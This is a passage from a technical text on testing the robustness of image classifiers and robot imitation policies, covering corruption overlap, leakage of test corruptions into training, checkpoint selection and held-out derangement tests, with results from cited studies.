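They then tried 512 schemes, one for each subset of nine basic transforms. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of corrupted test images, the rank correlation between this distance and the classifier's error was above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it already varies so much between ordinary images. "Glass blur" behaved more like noise than like blur, probably because it shuffles pixels at random, so grouping corruptions by name would have put it in the wrong family.

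If similarity explains much of the success on a benchmark, that success should shrink on dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that were farthest from ImageNet-C, the larger counterpart of CIFAR-10-C. They set the severities so that a plain classifier had about the same error on both benchmarks, and they fixed the selection method before looking at how the augmentation methods performed. Some of the results were:

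| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Advantage over plain training, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 points |

All seven augmentation methods tested on ImageNet had higher error on the new corruptions, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, lost nearly all its advantage, while AugMix, which mixes chains of varied transforms, kept more than half of its own. Five robust classifiers that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent increase in error, so the new corruptions were probably not harder in general.

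The drop may be an underestimate. One of the ten new corruptions, "blue sample noise", resembles impulse noise, although the measure placed it far away. When this corruption and a checkerboard corruption are excluded, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the plain classifier's 57.4%.

### Overlap measured by training

A more direct method is to train on one corruption and test on the other. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, train three identical classifiers: one on clean images, one with corruption A added and one with corruption B added. For each classifier they divide accuracy under a corruption by clean accuracy, which is the equivalent of success retained. The overlap in one direction is:

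(retained under B after training on A − retained under B after clean training) / (retained under B after training on B − retained under B after clean training)

Suppose A is motion blur and B is defocus blur. If a classifier's robustness to defocus blur is 0.5 after clean training, 0.7 after training on motion blur and 0.9 after training on defocus blur, the ratio is (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5), or one half. The overlap score averages this ratio with the one for the opposite direction and replaces negative results with zero. The ratio becomes unstable when clean training gives almost full robustness, because its denominator is then close to zero.

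On ImageNet-C, the three noise families overlapped strongly with one another. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression also overlapped significantly, and two network designs gave very similar results. If the draw for the cup arm had put noise into training and blur into the test, the two groups would not have been fully separate, despite their different names.

A split that puts images with a covered area in the test set seems less likely to overlap with training. Laugros and colleagues found that two of their own corruptions, a uniform border and a uniform square placed at random, had zero overlap with all 15 families in ImageNet-C. They tested four classifiers known for their robustness to ImageNet-C. Three did worse than an ordinary classifier on both the border and the square. The fourth, trained with AugMix, was slightly better on the border and no better on the square.

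Overlap also distorts averages, because a benchmark with overlapping corruptions gives too much weight to some kinds of robustness, as *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) points out. Three of ImageNet-C's 15 families are noises and four are blurs, so a method that helps with fine image detail can raise several of the averaged scores at once. Averaging within each group first, and then across groups, reduces this problem.

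The overlap score is expensive. Laugros and colleagues had to train thirty models, which took two weeks on one graphics processor, and a robot policy would also need closed-loop episodes. Later work offers cheaper measures, each with its own weakness:

- *Control+Shift* (2024) measures the distance from shifted images to their nearest neighbours in the training set. The loss of accuracy was mostly a linear function of this distance, and augmentation made the slope gentler. This predicts difficulty, but it doesn't identify which training corruption helped.
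- *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) asks people whether two images have the same corruption and checks whether their answers beat chance. Its stated limitation is that two corruptions can look different and still affect robustness in the same way.
- *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes DreamSim, a neural measure of visual similarity tuned on human judgements, as the best of its kind. A tester could use it in place of pixel distance.

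These measures all need images, so they can't compare late commands with skipped ones. The overlap score needs only success rates and works for any channel, so it is probably worth the extra work for the few pairs where the grouping is in doubt.

### Ways for the test to leak into training

The overlap that is easiest to miss comes from ordinary augmentation. Robot training code often shifts images by a few pixels and fills the gap with black, leaving a thin dark border. If the engineer holds out covered views for testing, the policy has already trained on a mild version of that corruption. Something similar may have happened in the experiments of Mintun and colleagues, where only AutoAugment did well on the checkerboard corruption. They suggest that AutoAugment's geometric transforms leave empty areas that resemble the checkerboard's hidden squares. The engineer should therefore list the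 default augmentations as training corruptions and include them when measuring similarity to the test corruptions.

Augmentation can also improve robustness without leaking test corruptions into training. Yoo and Yoon (2025) argue in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* that training on many slight alterations of each image leads to a flatter minimum, where the loss changes little when the network's weights change slightly. Flatness tightens their bound on the error under any shift in the data. In their experiments, augmentations with many samples close to the original image tended to improve robustness to several kinds of shift.

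Their bound also contains a term for the difference between the clean and corrupted distributions. If corrupted inputs can always be told apart from clean ones, that term equals 1. An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. The experimental pattern may still hold. To find out whether robustness is general or depends on the test corruptions resembling the training ones, the engineer has to test on dissimilar corruptions, as Mintun and colleagues did.

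Corruption families that are otherwise separate can overlap if they share an image operation. If the test software saves every corrupted frame as a JPEG file, all families carry the same compression artefacts, and training on any of them prepares the policy for part of the test. Mintun and colleagues applied their corruptions in memory and warned that loading them from compressed files can affect results. A simple check is to run the corruption software at zero severity and compare its output with the clean frames.

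Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the held-out corruption leaks information about that corruption, even if it was never used in training. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60%, and the engineer tests each on 50 episodes under the held-out corruption. The best score will be about 71% on average, by luck. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on fresh episodes removes this part of the error, but the engineer may still have picked settings that happen to suit that corruption. ImageNet-C has separate validation corruptions, but Mintun and colleagues say that these resemble the test corruptions too closely to solve the problem. *MedMNIST-C* (2024), a benchmark of corrupted medical images, evaluates its augmentation method once with training and test corruptions that differ in kind, and once with all corruptions. The second evaluation allows comparison with competing methods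 but includes corruptions used in training.

Pretraining data can cause the same leak, and usually nobody can inspect all of it. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) document a case from language models in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*. They train a small network to predict which of two replies people prefer, using comparisons about helpfulness, and test it on comparisons about harmlessness. The network's inputs come from a larger pretrained model whose training data included the same collection of comparisons, so the shift is new only to the small network. An engineer using a pretrained robot model can state in the claim which test corruptions the model is known to have seen, but unknown exposure limits what a passed test can show.

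### Choosing a model on other corruptions

The selection group is useful only if performance on one kind of corruption helps predict performance on another. Hanselle and colleagues tested this with image classifiers. They trained on clean CIFAR-10 images using many combinations of robustness methods, and then had to choose one combination and its settings. They sorted the 19 corruption families of CIFAR-10-C into noise, blur, weather and digital groups. Each group in turn served as the test, and they compared three ways of choosing:

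- lowest error on clean validation images
- lowest error on the other three corruption groups
- lowest error on the test group itself, which serves as an oracle

For every family and severity, they split the images into two fixed halves, one for selection and one for reporting. Even the oracle therefore gets its reported score on different images from those it used to choose. The average errors over their three runs, at medium severity, were:

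| Test group | Chosen on clean images | Chosen on other groups | Chosen on the test group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 44.7% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| Blur | 23.2% | 14.1% | 13.8% |
| Weather | 14.2% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| Digital | 14.0% | 11.9% | 10.0% |
| Average | 24.0% | 14.8% | 12.2% |

Selecting checkpoints on other corruptions closed 78% of the gap between selecting on clean data and the oracle. Checkpoint selection can also leak information about the test corruptions. In the noise row, a developer who both selects and reports on the noise group would claim an error of 14.0% instead of 21.5%, even with separate images for the report.

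Much of the improvement seems to come from one method, a form of adversarial training that uses small worst-case changes to each image. All 36 choices made using other corruptions included it, compared with 16 of 36 made using clean images. It reduced error on 15 corruption families but raised it by 6.2 points on low contrast and 2.6 points on fog, which may explain why the benefit was unreliable for the groups that contain those two families. The paper's text says that selecting on other corruptions helped for every held-out group, but its table shows that in one of the three runs, error rose from 12.7% to 12.8% for weather and from 12.3% to 13.4% for digital corruptions.

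The four groups also partly overlap. The digital group contains pixelation and JPEG compression, which overlapped with blur in experiments by Laugros and colleagues. This may partly explain why selection on the other groups came so close to the oracle on blur. One candidate method also adds weak Gaussian noise to the training images, and Gaussian noise is a test family in the noise group. A stricter protocol would drop candidates trained this way whenever noise is the test.

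The images also overlap, because every corruption uses the same 10,000 photographs. The selection half for one corruption and the reporting half for another share about half their photographs. Hanselle and colleagues checked whether this affected the result by allowing complete overlap, and the share of the gap closed did not change.

Selection also worked across severities. Selecting on the mildest versions of all families and testing on the strongest gave an average error of 27.5%, compared with 41.8% for selecting on clean data and 25.4% for the oracle. Selection and testing used the same families, so this result supports only a claim about new severities.

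For an imitation policy, the selection runs should be closed-loop, since Cowling found that ranking policies by their error on recordings can give the wrong order. It is unknown whether selection would transfer as well between corruptions as different as late commands and a covered camera. The classifier results all concern images, and transfer was weaker where the groups had less in common. Rotating the test group, as Hanselle and colleagues do, gives four results instead of one, but it uses every group for testing, so if the developer changes the method after seeing those results, a fair final test needs a new group.

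### Reading the final test with a ceiling policy

Suppose the cup arm's final test gives these invented success rates:

| Policy | Clean | Seen: noise and blur | Held out: covered view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, trained on clean recordings | 90% | 45% | 40% |
| Hardened on noise and blur | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Ceiling, trained on covered views | 90% | not needed | 60% |

The hardened policy retains 50/90 = 56% of its success on covered views, short of the claimed 70%. But the ceiling policy retains only 67%, so it would fall short too. At this severity the cover probably hides the cup in many episodes, and no amount of training on noise and blur could be expected to meet the target. The ratio that Laugros and colleagues use is more informative here. Hardening gained 10 of the 20 points between the plain policy and the ceiling, or half of what seemed attainable. If the ceiling had been 85%,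 the same 10 points would have been only 22% of the attainable gain, and the engineer would conclude that robustness to noise and blur had mostly failed to transfer.

The plain policy is just as necessary. Without it, someone might credit the hardening with the whole 50%, although the arm reached 40% without hardening. The seen condition shows whether the training worked. If a policy fails under its own training corruptions, we can learn little about transfer by testing it on new ones.

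The ceiling policy should have the same network, demonstrations and training time as the hardened policy, and be tested on new episodes. Laugros and colleagues corrupt half the images in each training batch, which works for camera faults because the expert's recorded action remains valid. This method doesn't work for late commands, so the engineer has to either record demonstrations with the delay switched on or pair each observation with the command the expert gave several steps later.

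A ceiling policy only estimates what is attainable, and a policy with more memory or better training could exceed it. The oracle of Hanselle and colleagues is a weaker reference because it uses the test corruptions to choose among finished classifiers, not to train them. The engineer would like to know before the test whether the 70% target is attainable, but would learn how the held-out corruption behaves by seeing the ceiling policy's results. A colleague who isn't developing the policy can run the ceiling policy in advance and report only whether the severity needs to change.

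## Held-out derangements and other rearrangement tests

A rearrangement moves a policy's input values to the wrong positions without changing them, whereas blur and noise change the values themselves. Suppose the cup arm reads eight sensor channels, seven for joint angles and one for the gripper opening. If a technician plugs the cables back in the wrong order, the policy still receives the same eight numbers, but the elbow's angle may arrive where the wrist's should be.

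A derangement is a permutation that leaves no item in its original place. The order 2-1-4-3 is a derangement of four items, while 2-1-3-4 is not, because items 3 and 4 stay where they were. A held-out derangement is a derangement of channels, labels or pairings that the developer keeps out of training and model selection and then uses as a test. The phrase does not seem to be an established name for a protocol, although researchers use both derangements and held-out tests.

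### Two tests with opposite pass marks

A mismatch test swaps an input between episodes. The cup arm might be given the table from one episode and the instruction from another, so that the instruction names the blue cup when the correct target is the red one. The swap destroys information, so a policy that uses the instruction should miss the correct target. If it still succeeds, it has found the target some other way, perhaps because the target was always nearer the arm.

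A recoding test rearranges the channels and keeps the new order for the whole episode. This preserves the information because anyone who knows the new order can restore the original one. A robust policy should succeed if it receives the new order or can infer it. If it can't do either, we learn little from its failure, because two orders may fit everything the policy has observed, as in the two-worlds argument.

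| | Mismatch test | Recoding test |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | An input, between episodes | Channels, within an episode |
| Information | Lost | Kept |
| A policy that uses the input | Should fail | Should succeed once it has the new order |
| A policy that ignores the input | Keeps its score | Keeps its score |

Given the last row, a good recoding result means little on its own, so the tester also needs a mismatch test on the same channels to show that the policy uses them.

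Researchers who build world models, networks that predict what will follow an action, routinely check them by shuffling actions across examples. If accuracy collapses, the model does use the actions, but the collapse does not show whether its predictions would stay the same if someone wrote the same commands in a different notation. It is easy to confuse shuffling with a test of that second property. Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, point out that shuffling is only a mismatch test, and that they had originally run four of their own settings this way.

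### Counting and drawing derangements

The number of derangements of n items is

D(n) = n! × (1 − 1/1! + 1/2! − 1/3! + … ± 1/n!)

For four items, this is 24 − 24 + 12 − 4 + 1 = 9. The sum starts with all 24 orders, then for each item subtracts the orders that keep it in place, adds back those subtracted twice, and so on. The recurrence D(n) = (n − 1) × (D(n − 1) + D(n − 2)) gives larger counts more quickly. For example, D(5) = 4 × (9 + 2) = 44.

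| Items | Permutations | Derangements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 120 | 44 | 36.7% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 14,833 | 36.8% |

As the number of items grows, the share of orderings that are derangements quickly approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%. The simplest way to draw a derangement is to shuffle all the items and start again if any is still in place. This takes about 2.7 tries on average, however many items there are, and makes every derangement equally likely. *AudioJev* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws its training orders this way. Repairing a failed shuffle by swapping the items still in place with their neighbours can make some derangements more likely than others.

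A cyclic shift, which moves every item the same number of places, avoids the retries. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026) describes a version for paired data that puts both sides of the pairs in the same random order and then shifts one side, so that no true pair survives. With a shift of one place, this method can only produce derangements that form a single loop through all the items, which for eight items means 5,040 of the 14,833 possible derangements.

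### What happens when an item stays in place

An ordinary random permutation of n items leaves one in place on average, whatever n is, because each item has a 1/n chance of staying. About 63% of permutations of eight channels leave at least one in place. If that includes the gripper reading, the test leaves the most important channel uncorrupted, and the cup arm may still time its grasp correctly.

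Instructions that still match their episodes after shuffling also make a mismatch test harder to interpret. Suppose each table has a red and a blue cup, each colour is the target in half the episodes, and a policy follows its instructions perfectly. If the tester shuffles the instructions at random, about half of them still name the original target, so success falls only to 50%, which could be mistaken for partial robustness. If every instruction names the wrong cup, success falls to zero. A policy that ignores the instructions and reaches for the nearer cup, which was always the target, stays at 100% in both tests.

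Each episode must receive an instruction with different content, not just one from a different episode. Deranging only the episode numbers doesn't guarantee this. With 100 episodes, 50 for each colour, 49 of the 99 instructions an episode could receive name the same colour as its own.

Estimates of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, have the same problem. Some methods train a network to tell true pairs from mismatched ones made by shuffling a batch. Letizia (2024), in *Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications*, argues that the true pairs left by a random shuffle invalidate the bound behind such estimates, and uses derangements instead. If shuffling a batch of N pairs leaves one true pair on average, no pair can be more than N times as common among the true pairs as among the shuffled ones. An estimate that averages the logarithm of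 this ratio therefore cannot exceed ln N, which is 4.9 for a batch of 128, even if the true value is 20.

Not every method is affected this much. *InfoBridge* (2025) compared the two kinds of shuffle in a different estimator, on problems with known answers of 10, 20, 40 and 80. Derangements reduced the average error from 12.2 to 10.5, and fresh random draws did about as well, at 10.6. For the largest problem, the estimate rose from 50.8 to 54.8. *InfoBridge* describes the gain as slight. Both estimates are far above the logarithm of any practical batch size, so the cap evidently doesn't apply to this estimator.

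### The hint in "nothing is in place"

Derangements have their own drawback, because the fact that no item is in its original place is itself a clue. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained small networks on pictures of handwritten digits. When they replaced every training label with a random incorrect digit, accuracy on test pictures fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, but the predictions still contained information about the true digit. Redrawing the labels from all ten digits, or shuffling them among the pictures, did not have this effect, because some labels remain correct by chance.

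The network probably learned to rate 7 as the least likely digit for pictures of a 7, because those pictures came with every label except 7. Someone who knew this could recover the right answer by choosing the least likely digit. With only two classes, replacing every label with a wrong one loses no information, since the true label is always the other one. A score far below chance therefore shows that a policy has learned something about the right answer.

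Knowing that no channel is in its original place leaves about 1/e of the possible channel orders, so this hint is worth about 1.44 bits. Identifying one order among all 40,320 orders of eight channels takes 15.3 bits, so the hint provides less than a tenth of the information needed. With three channels it narrows six orders to two, and with two channels it leaves only one.

A policy trained only on derangements could learn the rule that no channel stays in its original position. It would then do badly on the original order, and the clean episodes in the final test would reveal this. A few test permutations that leave some channels in place would show whether the rule also hurts performance in less extreme cases.

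### A drone that repeated its last command

Mismatch tests can explain a failure that does not show up in scores on recorded data. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy by behaviour cloning on about 5.5 million frames of an expert flying a simulated drone through forests. The policy's first velocity command had a median error of 0.02 m/s on held-out expert frames, but the policy completed none of 60 missions in closed-loop simulation.

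Lee then replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. Swapping the camera image or the goal changed the commanded velocity by a median of only 0.01 m/s. Swapping the drone's previous command, which was also an input, changed it by 0.85 m/s and brought it within 0.31 m/s of the correct command for the other frame. For comparison, the correct commands for two frames differed by a median of 1.13 m/s.

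The policy had mostly learned to repeat its last command. The expert flew smoothly, and each command was usually within about 0.02 m/s of the one before, so repetition scored almost perfectly on recordings. It was useless in flight because it didn't correct the drone's drift.

When Lee withheld the previous command, the policy copied the measured velocity instead. DAgger, which adds expert labels for the states the learner reaches, raised success to 21.1% of 180 missions. The resulting policies still copied their last command on expert frames, however. Four other recipes, including randomly removing the state inputs and giving extra weight to frames where the command changes, reached only 11.1 to 15.6%. Each recipe had a single training run, so the differences among them could be partly luck.

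The swaps needed only recorded frames, yet they revealed a fault that did not show in the error score. But on expert frames, the previous command and the image nearly always indicate the same action, so a policy can ignore the image there and still choose the right action. Lee therefore also ran the swaps on states the policies had reached themselves, which is the more relevant check for closed-loop behaviour.

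### The same robot in another notation

Robot commands provide a natural recoding test because an absolute target can be converted to an offset, and back, if the joint's current angle is known. For a joint at 30 degrees, "go to 35" and "move by 5" are the same command. Karim and Chlon trained world models on absolute targets and then gave them the same commands as offsets. Each model predicted the future scene and was scored by the rank of the true future among 384 candidates, where 1 is best.

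| Recorded task | Rank with familiar notation | Rank with the other notation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot, cabinet | 6.2 | 61.5 |
| Two-armed robot, coffee | 4.0 | 53.3 |
| Pushing a block on a plane | 66.2 | 169.8 |

On the cabinet task, the model's accuracy at picking the action that leads to a given goal, out of 32 candidates, fell from 53.1% in the original notation to 15.4% in the other. Training on both notations gave 44.3% in the original and 40.1% in the other, so most of the loss was avoidable. These results come from small prediction networks on recorded data, with three random seeds each, and the paper reports them as evidence of the direction of the effects more than their size. They don't show what a policy would do in a closed loop.

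The more transferable part of the study is its check that a supposed recoding preserves information. Karim and Chlon used a linear model to try to reconstruct each notation from the other. The fit was poor from the commands alone (R² of 0.757, where 1 is perfect) but nearly exact when the rest of the model's input was included (0.996). A tester who checked only the command channel would have wrongly rejected the recoding. The check also ruled out three of the four changes they had considered. One of these was switching cameras, where the two views had ranks of 6.6 and 23.3, so one camera was more informative than the other.

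Malladi, Sangwan and colleagues (2026), in *The Robot Is Not Its Description*, ran a closed-loop version called GaugeBench. It uses policies that control many simulated bodies and receive a description of each one. The policies learned by reinforcement, from a reward for moving forward, so the results bear on imitation policies only by analogy. The test keeps the robot fixed but rewrites its description in an equivalent form. A rewrite can reverse which direction of a joint counts as positive, change which angle counts as zero, or list the parts in a different order. These are the averages for three policies:

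| Condition | Average return | Return retained |
|---|---|---|
| 80 familiar robots, original descriptions | 4030.6 | – |
| 98 new robots | 1489.6 | – |
| Familiar robots, new zero angles | 3939.2 | 97.7% |
| Familiar robots, new order of parts | 1445.9 | 35.8% |
| Familiar robots, reversed joint directions | 146.6 | 3.6% |
| Familiar robots, all three changes | 51.6 | 1.4% |

Changing the description of a familiar robot thus reduced performance far more than switching to a new robot. Reordering alone reduced it about as much as a new robot did, but the reorderings were ordinary permutations that left 14.7% of the movable parts in place, so full derangements might have reduced it more.

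Two checks make these numbers credible as a recoding test. Before scoring a policy, Malladi and colleagues ran each pair of descriptions through 100 steps of random motor commands and required the physics to agree almost exactly. After scoring it, they converted the policy's inputs and actions back to the original notation, and the same weights earned exactly the original return in all 2,400 cases, so the recoded inputs contained all the information the policy needed.

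The physics check also ruled out an invalid test. When Malladi and colleagues repeated the experiment with modular robots in another simulator, they left out reordering because that simulator orders contacts by part number, so a new order could change how the robot moved. A drop in performance could then have come from the changed dynamics as well as the recoding. Reversing joint directions was a valid test there, and it reduced average progress from 1.36 m to 0.01 m, compared with 1.14 m on new designs.

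The description included which way each joint turned, but this convention never varied in training, so nothing required the policy to learn to use it. Malladi and colleagues trained three more policies with randomly reversed joints in half of the episodes. These policies retained 80.6% of their return under reversed directions, but only 30.9% when the order of parts and the zero angles changed too. Their return on the original descriptions also fell by about a tenth.

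### Working out the order during the episode

If a policy isn't given the new order, it has to infer it from how the channels behave. *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (Tang and Ha, 2021) presents a network designed for this purpose. Each input channel feeds its own copy of one small network, which also receives the policy's previous action. An attention layer then combines the copies' outputs in a weighted sum. The order of terms in a sum doesn't matter, so the result is mathematically the same for every order of the inputs.

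The previous action matters because the readings alone may be ambiguous. On a legged robot, the joint angles of different legs have the same limits and change in similar patterns. Knowing which motor just received a command helps identify the reading that responds to it.

On a task of swinging up a pole on a cart, an ordinary network scored 593 with its five inputs in the usual order and 38 with them shuffled. The order-independent network scored 472 and 471, respectively. Its score on clean episodes was lower than the ordinary network's because it needs some time at the start of each episode to identify its inputs. A ceiling policy trained only on the test order doesn't need this time, so its score overstates what a policy that must identify its inputs can attain.

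Tang and Ha also used behaviour cloning to turn an existing policy into an order-independent one. The teacher, which controlled a simulated four-legged robot, scored 2700, but only 232 when its inputs were shuffled. A clone with the new input layer scored 2034 with shuffled inputs, though its scores varied widely between episodes, and a larger clone scored 2579. An order-independent policy that learned by trial and error reached 2576 with the smaller network. Imitation can produce this kind of robustness, at least when the architecture guarantees it, but here it needed a larger network to match trial-and-error learning.

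The timing of the rearrangement made a large difference:

| New input order every | Pole on a cart | Four-legged robot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 107 | 2053 | −20 |
| 100 steps | 242 | 2406 | −10 |
| 500 steps | 407 | 2548 | 18 |
| Never | 472 | 2576 | 21 |

In Pong, where the policy received the screen as shuffled patches, reshuffling them mid-episode reduced a perfect score to a near-total defeat. The order of the inputs does not affect the network's output at any one moment, but the network accumulates information about each channel over time, and a reshuffle makes that information out of date. A test that fixes one order per episode would not have revealed this failure.

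Holding out a derangement adds nothing when testing a network of this kind, because its design treats all input orders alike. This guarantee covers only the inputs. Tang and Ha note that the order of the actions has to stay fixed, and that a policy would need feedback from the environment, including rewards, to learn what each rearranged action does.

Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, supplied that feedback. They started from Algorithm Distillation, which trains a network to imitate another algorithm's recorded learning history by predicting the next action from past observations, actions and rewards. In a small grid world with a hidden goal, the network's success fell when they permuted the 50 actions it had trained on. Adding permuted action sets to the training data did not help.

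The paper's alternative, Headless-AD, gives every action a new random code at each training step. Because the codes keep changing, the network can learn what an action does only from the history in its context. Headless-AD maintained its performance with permuted actions and with actions absent from training.

Varied training worked for Malladi and colleagues but failed for Sinii and colleagues. One likely reason is the size of the problem. In the first study, a joint can turn in only two directions, and the robot's description specifies which one applies. In the second, each of 50 actions can end up in any of 50 positions, and the policy can find out which only by trial and error. This explanation is a guess, because the architectures and tasks also differ, but it suggests that a result for a small, labelled recoding may not carry over to a large one that the policy has to infer.

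### New orders made of familiar parts

A held-out derangement can be new even if most of its single-channel assignments appeared in training. With eight channels, each channel can go to seven wrong positions, so there are 56 possible assignments, such as "elbow reading in the wrist position". Each derangement uses eight of them. A given assignment therefore has a 1/7 chance of appearing in a random derangement, and a (6/7)¹⁰, or 21%, chance of being absent from ten random training derangements.

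A held-out derangement will therefore contain about 79% familiar assignments on average, or 6.3 out of 8. With 30 training derangements, the figure rises to 99%, but the test order is still almost certainly new, because 30 is only 0.2% of the 14,833 possible derangements. A network that learns to decode each position separately could pass by recombining familiar assignments from training. That skill is useful but narrower than coping with any order.

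Malladi and colleagues' result on reversed joints deserves the same caution. For the median robot, there was only a 27% chance that the exact pattern of reversals in the test had appeared in training. They conclude that the policies generalised and did not simply recall specific descriptions. That seems right for whole patterns. But each joint has only two possible directions, and a long training run must have included both many times, so only the combination could have been new.

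A tester can remove the overlap by choosing the test derangement first and then drawing training derangements that differ from it in every position. If the test derangement shifts all eight channels by one place, 4,738 of the 14,833 derangements qualify, so the tester can still find them quickly by repeated shuffling.

Using only cyclic shifts is simpler. Eight channels have seven shifts that move every channel, and no two of them share an assignment. But a single number describes each shift, so a policy that identifies one channel can infer where all the others are, and it may pass by learning to detect a rotation. Derangements that are not shifts can test for this. If training uses shifts of one to four places, 46 of these derangements share no assignment with training. They move some channels by five places and others by six or seven. A policy that passes on a shift of five places but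 fails on these derangements has probably learned only rotation.

An engineer could also hold out a cycle type, which is the pattern of loops in a permutation. Of the 44 derangements of five items, 24 form one loop through all five, and the other 20 consist of a swapped pair and a loop of three. The policy could be trained on the single loops and tested on the others. However, every possible wrong assignment appears six times among the 24 single loops, so the test orders are new only in their overall pattern. The test could detect a policy that had memorised whole orders, but it would hardly affect one that decodes each position separately. The shuffle-and-shift method with a shift of one place produces only single loops, so anyone who uses it to draw training orders will hold out the other cycle types unintentionally.

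With very few items, there are few or no derangements to hold out. Two items have one derangement and three have two. This limit applied when Lv and colleagues trained an audio model to answer multiple-choice questions with 2 to 36 options. They showed the model each question twice, in its original order and in a random derangement. The training rewarded correct answers in both versions and penalised differences between the probabilities the model gave the same answer in each. Yes-or-no questions have only one derangement, so their second version always swapped the two options.

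This training reduced the divergence between the two sets of probabilities when the answers appeared in a new random order. The divergence was 43.8% lower on one benchmark and 60.5% lower on another than for a model trained only on the original order. The effect on the model's actual answers was smaller. On the second benchmark, the share of answers that changed with the order fell from 18.20% to 15.44%.

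Over thousands of questions, training must have covered every assignment of a short list many times, and the test orders were ordinary random ones, so only the questions were new. These results support derangements as a training method, but they don't test whether a model can handle a kind of rearrangement that was missing from training.

### Passing by doing the same thing everywhere

A policy can also pass a rearrangement test by becoming less discriminating. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) studied teams of simulated agents that must spread out to cover several landmarks. One network takes a list of the agents' observations and chooses each agent's action, which should stay the same if the list is reordered. The policies were trained with reinforcement learning, some with an extra penalty for actions that depended on the order.

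| Team and training | Agents whose action changes with the order | Steps on which all agents act alike |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents, no penalty | 49.8% | 18.7% |
| Three agents, weak penalty | 19.6% | 73.9% |
| Three agents, stronger penalty | 11.2% | 87.8% |
| Four agents, no penalty | 33.1% | 58.2% |
| Four agents, weak penalty | 0% | 100% |

The four-agent policy with the weak penalty has a perfect robustness score because it gives every agent the same action at every step, so the order of the list can't matter.

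The task score did not reveal the collapse in this case. The collapsed four-agent policy had a return of −28.0, the best of the six settings in the paper's results, compared with −58.4 without the penalty. (The paper's text attributes the best return to a much weaker penalty, but that setting scored −43.1.) Each four-agent setting had only one training run, and returns varied widely between runs with three agents, so the high score may well be luck. Still, a reader who looked only at return and robustness would have picked the collapsed policy.

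The rearrangements were also mild. Reversing a list of three agents leaves the middle one in place, and one of the six possible random orders changes nothing. If all six were equally likely, the unpenalised policy's 49.8% corresponds to about 60% among the orders that moved an agent.

Thakur and Singhal recommend reporting how varied the actions are alongside return and robustness. The same advice applies to a single arm. A policy that never moves, like the one in Cowling's trials, outputs the same commands however its channels are ordered, so it would get a perfect consistency score. Its success rate would expose the problem. A mismatch test would too, because the commands would stay the same when the images came from a different episode.

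## Experiments that train on some corruptions and test on others

Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on distorted photographs. The classifiers outperformed people on the distortion they had trained on but did very badly on others. A classifier trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) performed at about chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to a person.

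Five studies from 2026 ran related experiments with closed-loop policies. In some of them, robustness carried over to new corruptions, mostly when the new corruption changed the image in much the same way as one used in training. How much robustness carried over is less clear, because most of the studies lack the comparison needed to measure it.

### One policy for each corruption

Kirdwichai and colleagues ran the most complete experiment, on a simulated four-legged robot that crosses ramps, gaps, hurdles and steps. They first trained a teacher policy by reinforcement learning, giving it exact measurements of the terrain. They then used a version of DAgger to train student policies, which see only depth images, to copy the teacher. The students are imitation policies, but their expert was another network, which could label any state with an action.

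One student trained only on clean images. Four others, with the same ordinary convolutional network, each trained on one corruption. At the strongest settings, which the tests used, the corruptions were:

- **Flying pixels:** 10% of the pixels show a random depth.
- **Gaussian noise:** every depth reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 cm.
- **Missing patches:** 20% of the pixels drop out, in patches that change over time.
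- **Vine:** a strip close to the camera crosses the view in 20% of frames.

The table shows how often the robot reached all eight checkpoints on its route:

| Trained on | Clean | Flying pixels | Gaussian noise | Missing patches | Vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 85.9% | 9.3% | 37.3% | 4.4% | 38.1% |
| Flying pixels | 91.1% | 87.0% | 84.0% | 13.4% | 46.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 88.0% | 66.3% | 86.3% | 17.3% | 41.4% |
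| Missing patches | 77.9% | 35.6% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 41.3% |
| Vine | 88.3% | 1.9% | 25.3% | 3.5% | 83.0% |

The student trained on clean images averaged 22% over the four corruptions. The other students, each trained on one corruption, averaged 81% on that corruption and 37% on the other three. Training on a different corruption therefore gave about a quarter of the improvement that came from training on the tested one.

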